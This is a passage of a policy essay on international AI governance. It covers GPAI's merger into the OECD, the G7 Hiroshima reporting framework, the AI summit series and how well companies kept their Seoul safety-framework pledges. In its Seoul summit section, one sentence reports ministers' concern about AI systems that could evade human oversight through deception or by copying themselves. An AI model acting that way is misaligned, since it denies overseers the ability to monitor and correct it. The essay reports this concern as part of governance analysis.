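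Wyckoff and Bryson agree that the experts were frustrated and that GPAI's purpose was unclear, but they draw opposite lessons. Wyckoff advises the UN to use an existing body rather than build a new one, and expects the OECD to solve GPAI's problems. Backovsky and Bryson count the OECD among several rival organisations that are not ready to govern AI internationally. They prefer the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines political and technical work and has a secretariat with enough autonomy to contradict powerful members. In 2003 the agency's head told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contrary to the US position.

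Both accounts come from people with a stake in the argument. Wyckoff formerly managed the OECD directorate that, according to Brookings, hosted GPAI, and the commentary criticises the Montreal and Paris centres while praising the OECD. Bryson was one of the experts whose treatment the article criticises, and many of its conversations took place under a rule that forbids naming the speakers. The most reliable point is therefore the one on which both accounts agree, that governments and experts had incompatible ideas of GPAI's job and nobody had the authority to settle the question early.

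### The merger

An expiring contract forced the decision, which the Brookings commentary does not mention. Canada, France and the OECD had agreed to house the secretariat until December 2023. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a new agreement but failed, according to the concept note that GPAI (2024) prepared for its ministers. They extended the existing one by six months, to 30 June 2024. A working group that began with 18 members met five times to find a lasting solution. It offered two options: keep GPAI's structure but move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name.

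Officials from the member countries chose the joint partnership on 7 March. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada discussed GPAI privately at the G7 summit in June, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024). Ministers then had until 28 June to comment on the final text, and silence counted as approval. The merger took effect on 1 July, the day after the old arrangement expired. Governments made the choice, but GPAI's secretariat, which already worked inside the OECD, wrote the proposal at their request and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

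| Function | GPAI before the merger | GPAI since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Small secretariat at the OECD | OECD secretariat |
| Agenda preparation | Secretariat and the three chairs | OECD secretariat and a steering group |
| Follow-up | Secretariat helps carry out council decisions | Secretariat carries out the work programme |
| Expert analysis | Unpaid experts, with help from the centres | OECD secretariat drafts reports with the experts |
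| Convening participants | Secretariat for governments, centres for experts | OECD secretariat for both |
| Money and staff | Equal voluntary shares; centres paid by their own governments | OECD budget and small fees; centres paid as before |

The most important change is that the new secretariat writes the reports, whereas the old one had to stay out of substantive work. It drafts an outline with the experts, takes comments from governments, writes the full text and submits it to a plenary of all members for approval. GPAI's experts and the OECD's own network became a single community, which now has more than 500 experts. The centres can still run projects outside the common programme, but they must give members three weeks to comment and then publish under a separate, affiliated brand.

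Neither set of rules provides for regular checks on whether member governments keep their promises, though the old terms did let members expel, by a two-thirds vote, a country that had abandoned the shared values.

Funding is now much steadier. All OECD countries contribute to the organisation's core budget, which pays for most of the secretariat's AI work, and governments can add voluntary funds for particular projects. Members from outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year. At the time of the merger there were six of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), so their fees came to only €120,000 a year. Hosts still pay for ministerial meetings.

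The merged body started with 44 countries on six continents (OECD, 2024). Members from outside the OECD take part on an equal footing, and their citizens were to become eligible for jobs in the secretariat. But the partnership's budget is part of the OECD's, which OECD members adopt. The plenary also decides by consensus, whereas the old council could settle a dispute by a two-thirds vote. This gives every country more control over the common work, but it also means any one of them can delay it.

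China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. To join GPAI, it would have to adhere to the OECD's AI principles, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and win the consent of every member, including the United States, which had joined to counter China. OECD officials did not comment on whether China might join when the merger was announced. The OECD can provide a permanent staff for its members and their partners, but China has no say over what that staff does.

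The merger fits poorly in a commentary that praises networks. GPAI had spread its work over separately funded offices in different countries, and its members decided that two overlapping secretariats cost too much. They put the staff, the core budget and the experts under one organisation. The merger is good evidence that an existing body can rescue a struggling one, but it worked by centralising the secretariat's tasks.

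### GPAI since the merger

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026, bringing its membership to 46 countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. In 2024 officials had said they would give priority to recruiting low- and middle-income countries, especially in Africa. Both new members are high-income countries, and Senegal is still the only African member. Countries outside the OECD can take leading roles, as Singapore did when it co-chaired the February 2026 ministers' meeting with South Korea.

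The centres have stayed active with money from their own governments. The OECD's *Advancing human-centric AI* describes a 2025 workshop held by the Tokyo centre, where experts and officials designed new projects. The British government provided over £1.2 million to develop Weave, an open database of electricity readings from more than two million British homes, which the Montreal centre helped to build. Foreign public money can therefore support a centre's joint project, although some or all of this money may have gone to Montreal's British partner.

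GPAI (2026) lists the secretariat's current work in its summary of the February meeting. The OECD is expanding its database of national AI policies and adding live data on computing capacity and investment. It is analysing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and writing a policy toolkit for countries, including non-members. It also runs the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct and is adding to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, partly to help deliver a project of the New Delhi summit. The work on the framework and the catalogue fits Wyckoff's idea of a distributed secretariat, because permanent staff at one body are continuing work that began at another. Most of the list, though, is expert analysis. The policy database could help somebody check whether governments have kept their promises, but the summary does not assign anyone that task.

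Ministers have produced less. Under the merger plan, they would adopt a statement or declaration every year. As of June 2026, the latest text in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* was from their December 2024 meeting in Belgrade, and the New Delhi meeting ended with a summary by the two co-chairs. The staff continued their work, guided by the Belgrade declaration, which was fourteen months old by the time of the New Delhi meeting.

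## The G7's Hiroshima Process and the OECD

The OECD's reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct comes closer than anything else in AI governance to what Wyckoff describes. The G7 wrote the code under Japan's presidency in 2023, gave the reporting work to the OECD under Italy's in 2024, and kept the arrangement under Canada and France. By June 2026 the G7's leaders had moved on to other subjects, but the OECD was still running the reporting.

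### From a Japanese proposal to the OECD AI Principles

The G7 and the OECD had worked this way before, on the AI principles. These grew out of a proposal that Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, made at a ministers' meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016. Ministers took up the subject again in Turin in 2017, with Italy in the chair. The OECD then convened a group of experts, who drafted the text between September 2018 and February 2019, and governments adopted it in May 2019.

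The five principles apply to anyone who develops or runs an AI system. Under these principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results, and work robustly and safely. The people who run it should be accountable. Five accompanying recommendations to governments cover research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. Neither the principles nor the recommendations are legally binding.

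The text still spread quickly. In June 2019 the G20 adopted principles that repeat the OECD's five almost word for word, extending them to China and other countries outside the OECD. The EU later based its legal definition of an AI system on the OECD's.

G7 leaders had little to do with the early stages. In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) counted the AI commitments that leaders made at each summit and found none in 2016 or 2017. Ministers and officials had therefore been working on the subject for two years before leaders made their first AI commitments in 2018. This shows that such work can continue without leaders' attention.

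Japan's government also helped the OECD keep the idea going. Japan made the proposal as chair of the G7 and was chairing the G20 when that group adopted the result three years later.

### What the code of conduct contains

At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders told their ministers to work with the OECD and GPAI to set up a working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. On 30 October the leaders issued a short list of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In December ministers added a version of the principles for everyone who supplies or uses such systems.

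The code lists eleven actions. Before releasing a system, developers should test it for dangers, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and reduce the risks they find. After release, they should watch for weaknesses and misuse. They should tell the public what the system can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and publish their policies for managing risk. The other actions cover security against theft and sabotage, marking AI-generated content, safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

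The code is voluntary and sets no thresholds. A developer that tests a model for a week and one that tests for six months can both say they have tested it. Outsiders therefore learn very little from the code unless companies explain what they did, and in 2023 nobody was collecting those explanations.

### How a company reports

The G7 has no staff of its own to do the collecting. In March 2024 its digital ministers issued the Trento Declaration in Italy, and their working group then called on the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. Leaders backed the plan at their Apulia summit in June. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary from Italy's presidency, describes how the OECD drafted questions with G7 governments and outside experts, then tested them from 9 July to 6 September with 20 organisations from ten countries.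 The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September and spent the rest of the year refining the questions and designing an online form.

Italy's term ended on 31 December, before the framework was launched. The OECD launched it on 7 February 2025, five weeks into Canada's presidency, and invited the first reports by 15 April. This is the clearest case of the OECD doing a secretariat's job for the G7, since the work came out under a different chair from the one that had commissioned it.

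A company answers questions based on the code's eleven actions. The questions cover how it identifies and manages risks, how it protects its information, what it tells the public, who is responsible inside the company, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it funds, and what it does for wider human interests. The company must answer every question, attest that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months.

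The OECD publishes the answers in full. Under its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD secretariat checks that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that any links work, but does not assess whether the answers are true. Customers, researchers, journalists and officials are left to do that, and the rules do not require any of them to read the reports or respond.

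Organisations that commit to the code and complete a report appear on an OECD web page under a shared brand. Under the OECD's rules, a listing does not certify compliance or endorse a company's practices, so the French Foreign Ministry overstated the arrangement when it described it as a way to certify organisations that follow the code.

A company that never reports faces no consequences, but one that has reported may lose its listing if it goes more than a year without reporting again, ignores a request for further information, or is found to have acted against its own report. The OECD does not verify reports, so an outsider would probably have to discover a false one before the company lost its listing.

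### What the first reports contained

The OECD's 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but also small advisory firms and educational institutions.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Many organisations reported using adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger additional safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Only a few organisations were exploring the security problems of artificial general intelligence.

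Organisations were furthest behind the code on marking AI-generated content. Most told users about AI through their policies or the design of their products, but technical tools such as watermarks were mainly at the pilot stage and at larger firms. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly gave the information in contracts, which outsiders cannot normally read.

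These findings are useful, and no government had them in this form before, but they describe what companies wrote about themselves. For example, the OECD summary reports that investment in AI safety is growing. This was the first round of reports, so there are no earlier ones to compare with, and that finding has to rest on the companies' own accounts.

The reports were also hard to compare. The OECD had defined advanced AI broadly enough to include small teams that adapt existing models, whose answers have little in common with those of a company training the most powerful ones. Participants asked for clearer guidance, simpler forms and separate questions for different kinds of organisation. They strongly objected to any ranking, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

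They have a point, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. But a careful report and a thin one are listed the same way. Governments can learn from the reports which practices are common, but cannot easily tell which companies are following the code.

### The 2026 revision and who has reported

The OECD acted on much of this advice. It announced a pilot of a new version of the form in Tokyo in March 2026 and launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, the day before the G7's digital ministers met there. The form now separates companies that develop models from those that build applications and those that only deploy them, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it (OECD, 2026). It also covers AI agents, and the OECD particularly wants small and medium-sized businesses to use it.

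By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026.

| Organisation's country | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |

France accounts for all of the growth. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in the year that France chaired the G7 and hosted the launch of the new version. The rotating chair evidently still matters, even with a permanent office running the system, because a host government can recruit companies at home in a way that an office serving dozens of countries cannot. However, Italy, which commissioned the framework, has yet to produce a report.

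The figure of 60 is also a weaker measure of reporting by advanced AI developers than it seems. A Korean preparatory school has reported twice, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has reported once. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which build powerful models, have not reported, and neither has any organisation in China.

Renewals are the better test of follow-up because the rules require a report every year. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had a new report on the OECD's site by the end of November 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so most of the leading American developers in the scheme have stayed in it. The other nine had all gone more than twelve months without a new report, though their old ones are still on the site. Amazon and SoftBank are the largest of the nine. TELUS Digital is another, although its parent company did report.

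Five of the nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, were among the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to complete the new form. Mistral also pledged. Six months later, only about 20 of those that pledged had a 2026 report on the site. Some reports may still be on their way, since the OECD published 31 of the year's 35 on a single day in October. Even so, anyone can compare the OECD's lists of pledges and reports to see which companies have yet to do what they promised. The OECD keeps these records, but the strongest step its published rules allow it to take against late companies is to remove their names from a web page.

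### Japan after its presidency

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process, is one part of the work that never moved to the OECD. Japan started it in May 2024, during Italy's G7 presidency, and it is the main way for countries outside the G7 to take part. It had 70 members in August 2026, counting the European Union, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They include the United States, India, Nigeria and Brunei.

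Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened the group in Tokyo in February 2025 and again in March 2026. It reports that 190 participants attended the second meeting, which the OECD and the World Bank co-hosted. Members agreed on a plan of voluntary activities for the coming year, and the ministry has set a third meeting for 17 and 18 February 2027. A parallel group for companies and other organisations grew from 38 members in March 2026 to more than 50 in November.

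Of the six secretariat functions, the OECD handles the records, the analysis and what follow-up there is, while Japan does most of the convening outside the G7. This supports Wyckoff's claim that somebody keeps the work going, but only partly supports the idea that the web of institutions does it. Japan is probably motivated by the fact that the process is named after a Japanese city. Takaichi, who made the original proposal in 2016, was prime minister by the time of the second Tokyo meeting and sent it a message of support. A less interested government might let the Friends Group lapse, and nobody else is obliged to take it over.

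### Canada and France set other priorities

Canada's summit at Kananaskis in June 2025 produced more AI commitments than any earlier G7 summit. Kirton counted 47 in the leaders' statement on AI, but only eight mentioned any risks. When Canada last hosted, in 2018, the summit made 24 AI commitments, and 21 of them dealt with risks. The 2025 statement was mostly about helping governments and small businesses adopt AI and about finding the energy to run it.

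The leaders mentioned the Hiroshima Process in five of the 47 commitments, but gave it a different purpose. They promised to use its results to build consumers' trust, to turn its principles into tools for small businesses and to raise awareness of the OECD's reporting framework. Version 2.0 focuses on smaller firms, which fits those commitments well. The OECD seems to have kept the framework going partly by adapting it to what each new chair wanted.

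Companies that deploy AI can also cause harm, and a simpler form may bring in many that would never have completed the old one. But the G7 wrote the code for developers of advanced AI, and the staff time spent on each reform for small businesses could have gone into getting better answers from the largest developers.

At France's digital ministers' meeting on 29 May 2026, the G7 (2026) ministers commended the revised framework, called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" and credited Japan, Italy, Canada and the OECD. They also promised to start discussions with the network of AI safety institutes and the OECD on making different ways of assessing AI risk easier to compare.

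Less than three weeks later, the leaders met at Évian and issued nine joint texts. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) lists their subjects, including critical minerals, Ebola, drug smuggling and children's safety online. None was mainly about governing AI, and the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process. They dealt with advanced AI in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss its risks and opportunities, including those in the financial sector, and asked the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to share more information.

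On 12 June, three days before the summit opened, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) describes how the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies then joined the G7 leaders to discuss access to such models and the threats they pose. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Bitter argues that the substance of these talks made up for the small number of commitments.

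The annual questionnaire could not have helped with any of this, because it doesn't cover who gets access to a model or what happens when a government withdraws one. The OECD had kept the G7's 2023 project running, but by 2026 the G7 leaders had a different problem and looked to finance officials, cybersecurity experts and the companies.

### Whether an office can sustain work that leaders ignore

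This evidence suggests that the Hiroshima Process can continue whatever G7 leaders do, at least for a while and for some kinds of work. Most of the 2026 reports appeared on the OECD's site after Évian, and the OECD is preparing another analysis of reports that arrived by 1 September. Collecting and publishing reports requires staff, a website and companies that see some benefit in taking part. Several companies told the OECD that writing a report had improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams, so they may have reason to keep reporting.

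Évian was a mild test, though, because the ministers had recently endorsed the framework. G7 ministers often support work that leaders ignore, and the OECD AI Principles started out that way. The OECD would find it much harder to continue this work if the ministers lost interest too.

Even with support, an OECD office cannot put pressure on companies. An official can remind Amazon that its report is late, but a head of government could ask the company's executives for it in person. G7 leaders met technology executives at Évian, but their statement gives no sign that they asked for late reports. Without pressure from leaders, the framework will tend to attract mainly organisations that already want to report.

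### Scoring the promises of G7 governments

The OECD's framework tracks companies. The governments' own promises fall to the G7 Research Group, which has published annual compliance reports since 1996. Its analysts choose a few commitments from each summit and give each member, including the EU, +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress and −1 for failure. They then convert the average into a percentage:

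$$\text{compliance} = 50 \times (\text{average score} + 1)$$

A member that partly keeps a promise therefore scores 50%, which makes the results look better than they would on a pass-or-fail test.

The G7's compliance scores on AI are high. The leaders' 2023 promise to establish the Hiroshima Process got 100%. The G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) gives 94% to a 2024 promise about inclusive uses of AI at work, because France complied partly and everyone else fully. In *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) give 88% to both the 2025 promise to support AI in small businesses and the one to use AI in energy systems.

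None of this shows whether the Hiroshima Process works. The 2023 promise was to set up discussions by the end of the year, which is easy to keep and check. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from Kananaskis, and none of the 20 concerned the process or the OECD framework. Kirton gives average compliance of 92% for AI, against 78% for all G7 subjects, but the AI figure rests on four of the 32 AI commitments that leaders had made by 2023. Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* gives a lower figure, 74%, for a wider sample of 22 promises on digital subjects in general.

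Unpaid scholars and students produce these scores, which are the most regular follow-up on the promises G7 governments make about AI. The group times an interim report for the handover between presidencies each January, when a secretariat would remind the new chair of unfinished business. The report has no direct financial support. Its analysts have no official role, and governments are free to ignore them.

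### The American presidency of 2027

Little is known about the United States' plans for AI when it takes the G7 chair in January. The digital ministers welcomed its presidency at the end of their Paris declaration but gave it no specific task. In December 2025, Kirton expected technology, "with AI at its core", and energy to be central to the summit that President Trump will host. The G7 Research Group notes that the United States' published priorities for its 2026 G20 presidency include "unleashing innovation". If the G7 agenda is similar, AI will get plenty of attention, but more for its economic value and for access to American models than for reporting on risk.

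Some of the Hiroshima work should continue regardless. Companies can submit reports at any time, the OECD still has to complete its next analysis, and Japan's February meeting comes only seven weeks after the handover. The American government has given no public sign of wanting to end the work. It belongs to the Friends Group and joined the other G7 members in commending the new framework.

Even with the work at the OECD, the United States could still object if it wanted to narrow the reporting framework or stop its next revision. The framework is part of GPAI's programme, and GPAI decides by consensus, so the United States could object there as well as in the G7. The OECD therefore protects the work if a new G7 chair neglects it, but much less if the chair opposes it.

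## The AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva

A G7 country knows years ahead when it will hold the presidency. The AI summits have no set order of hosts, no permanent staff and no fixed membership. Each host government picks the subject, invites the guests and finds the money. Because a host inherits almost nothing, other bodies in the regime complex should have been most useful at these summits if they do the work of a secretariat.

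### How the subject widened

Britain called the first summit to agree on next steps for developing the most powerful AI systems safely, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On its first day, 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, 2023). The declaration is about 1,300 words long and describes the risks that advanced AI could pose. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report. Governments had announced the first AI safety institutes shortly before the summit.

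Britain had secured hosts for the next two summits before the Bletchley meeting ended. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea would hold one within six months and France another about a year later.

At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

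The second summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, took place mostly online. South Korea and Britain ran it together and added innovation and inclusivity to the original topic, safety, as Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) explains. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, whose text appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China sent a delegation in person but did not sign it.

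Ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which advanced AI would pose severe risks. Their concerns included systems that could "evade human oversight" through deception or by copying themselves, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

France then shifted the focus away from safety at its AI Action Summit in February 2025, which had five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust in AI, and global governance. Velasco pointed out in *The AI Summit Series* shortly before the summit that safety was one topic within the workstream on trust. About sixty countries and international organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which contained no thresholds for severe risk.

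Britain, which had started the series fifteen months earlier, refused to sign the statement, as did the United States. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, shifted the series' focus towards development. It laid foundations for sharing AI resources more widely and for AI in many languages, according to participants in a workshop described in *Collective Stewardship* (2026) by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups. The Initiative also reports that organisations from developing countries took part in a way they had not at earlier summits. More than eighty countries endorsed the New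 Delhi Declaration, this time including the United States.

| Summit | Host's main subject | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety of advanced AI | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest and the economy | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, without the United States and Britain |
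| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access to AI | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

Some of the widening reflects each host's view of itself. *AI Summit in Geneva*, published by Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, makes this point by contrasting the concern at Bletchley about threats to humanity's existence with the Korean mix of economic innovation and security and the French interest in AI's effects on society.

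Velasco regards the widening as a mistake. Heads of government and company executives already attend the G7, the G20, the GPAI ministers' meeting, UNESCO's ethics forum, the World Economic Forum and the UN's AI for Good summit. They will skip a summit that adds nothing to these, and those who come cannot engage seriously with five workstreams in two days. A host with a small civil service is even less likely to continue all its predecessors' projects. Meanwhile, declarations on different topics pile up until nobody can keep track of what governments have agreed.

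This is a good argument if the series exists to deal with advanced AI. Governments in Africa or Latin America may reasonably see things differently, since a summit on the most powerful models is about technology controlled by a few companies elsewhere. Far more countries signed at New Delhi than at Bletchley, which suggests that the wider subject attracted them. AI governance generally involves this trade-off between breadth and depth.

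Besides the change of hosts, another cause was that both Britain and the United States changed government between the Seoul and Paris summits. A permanent secretariat could have sent the Paris organisers a list of unfinished work from Seoul, but it could hardly have persuaded the new American administration to sign.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. The commitments are the best test of what happens to a summit promise because they came with a deadline. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories. Nine are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), two are South Korean (Samsung and Naver) and two are from the United Arab Emirates (the Technology Innovation Institute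 and G42). The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China.

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the French summit. A safety framework is a company's own policy for deciding when a model has become too dangerous and what to do about it. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments, which work roughly like this:

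1. The company assesses a model's risks across its life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and monitors how close its models come to them.
3. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. It decides in advance what it will do if a model crosses one. In the extreme, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
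5. It keeps investing in its ability to do all this.
6. It assigns people and resources inside the company to the job.
7. It tells the public how it is carrying out the commitments, and gives its home government or another trusted body any details too sensitive to publish.
8. It explains what part outsiders play in checking its risks and its adherence to the framework.

According to a footnote in the commitments, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But the commitments do not name anyone to make that assessment, or to collect the frameworks and check whether they arrived on time. Companies may also change their approach, as long as they publicly explain why.

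Several experts whom the British government quoted at the launch expected regulation to follow. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed the pledge but said that governments would also have to regulate. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought the pledge would help lay the foundation for national laws.

### Who checked

The UK government published the list of signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It last updated the page on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened and the frameworks fell due, to add organisations that had joined since Seoul. The updated page did not record which signatories had kept the promise.

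Non-profit groups did that instead. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public index of the frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that the index contained twelve by March 2025. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, making twenty. Six of them had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

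That leaves ten of the original sixteen with a framework, which agrees with a separate count by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that graded the sixteen after the deadline in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the group found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025) named Meta and xAI among the companies that had not kept every part of the promise. Both had published frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft, so the four companies that partly met the commitments had probably published inadequate frameworks.

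Ten out of sixteen is a better result than it first appears, because the ten include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which together trained most of the world's leading models at the time. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, which is reasonable evidence that it made a difference.

The Seoul summit deserves less credit for the earliest frameworks, because companies began publishing them in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When OpenAI published an account for the Paris summit of how it had met its Seoul pledges, it cited the Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted in 2023, before it made those pledges.

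The same six companies that missed the Paris deadline still had no framework on METR's list in December 2025. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes. The Paris deadline had passed and the India summit set no new one, so these companies had little reason to hurry.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

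Publishing a framework meets the literal terms of the Seoul promise, but the framework may contain little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the twelve frameworks that existed. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a company credit for each practice its framework committed it to.

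Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores are only partly due to holding a young industry to the standards of an established one.

The area most central to the Seoul text, defining how much risk a company would tolerate, was among the weakest, with every company scoring below 25 per cent. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company has crossed one. Many frameworks also state that the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, and several measure risk against what competitors are doing, so if one company lowers its standards, the rest can follow.

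Stelling and colleagues judged the documents and did not investigate what companies do in practice, which could be better or worse. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions. Few published a log of changes with reasons, so outsiders usually could not tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The Seoul text had called for such reasons.

### Compliance in 2026

The retreat has since become more obvious. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published grades for nine companies, seven of which had signed in Seoul. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that even the leaders in safety were backing away from earlier commitments, and named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

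| Seoul signatory | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | D− |
| Mistral | No | F |

Z.ai's grade is slightly above a fail, so the company may have published something since December, or the graders may have given it credit for other documents. The grades are the institute's own judgements and cover more than whether a company met the Seoul deadline. Even so, no signatory got an A two years after promising a framework.

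Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to say whether a company has broken the promise. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, cited that decision when it organised a statement against the company in November. Under the Seoul text, signatories may revise their approach if they explain why, but they also promise not to develop a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. The summit series has no body to decide whether the new policy satisfies both clauses.

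Auditors have not filled that role either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

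Legislators have started to require safety frameworks by law, much as Bengio and Hendrycks hoped. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish one. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must give their framework to the EU's AI Office.

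This history fits awkwardly with Wyckoff's idea of a distributed secretariat. Small non-profits with no official role followed up the Seoul promise by counting the frameworks, and the people who can now impose fines work for a US state. The international bodies contributed much less. The ITU usefully recorded the Midas Project's results in its annual report but did not do the checking itself. The OECD was building its own questionnaire for the G7 at the time, and nobody had asked it to collect the Seoul frameworks.

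### What informality gained

The informal format got companies to take part. In Seoul, a Chinese company and an Emirati institute made the same commitments on the same day as OpenAI and Google. Velasco argues that a forum built around states, such as the G7 or the G20, could not have produced these commitments. That slightly overstates the case, since companies do report on the G7's code of conduct, but governments wrote that code and no organisation in China has reported under it.

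Neither Meta nor xAI has filed a report under the G7's Hiroshima Process, even though an OECD office invites them to, yet each published a framework for the Paris summit deadline. A summit that prime ministers attend can apparently prompt companies to act when a questionnaire does not. The OECD's advantage comes later, when companies' yearly reports to it are due.

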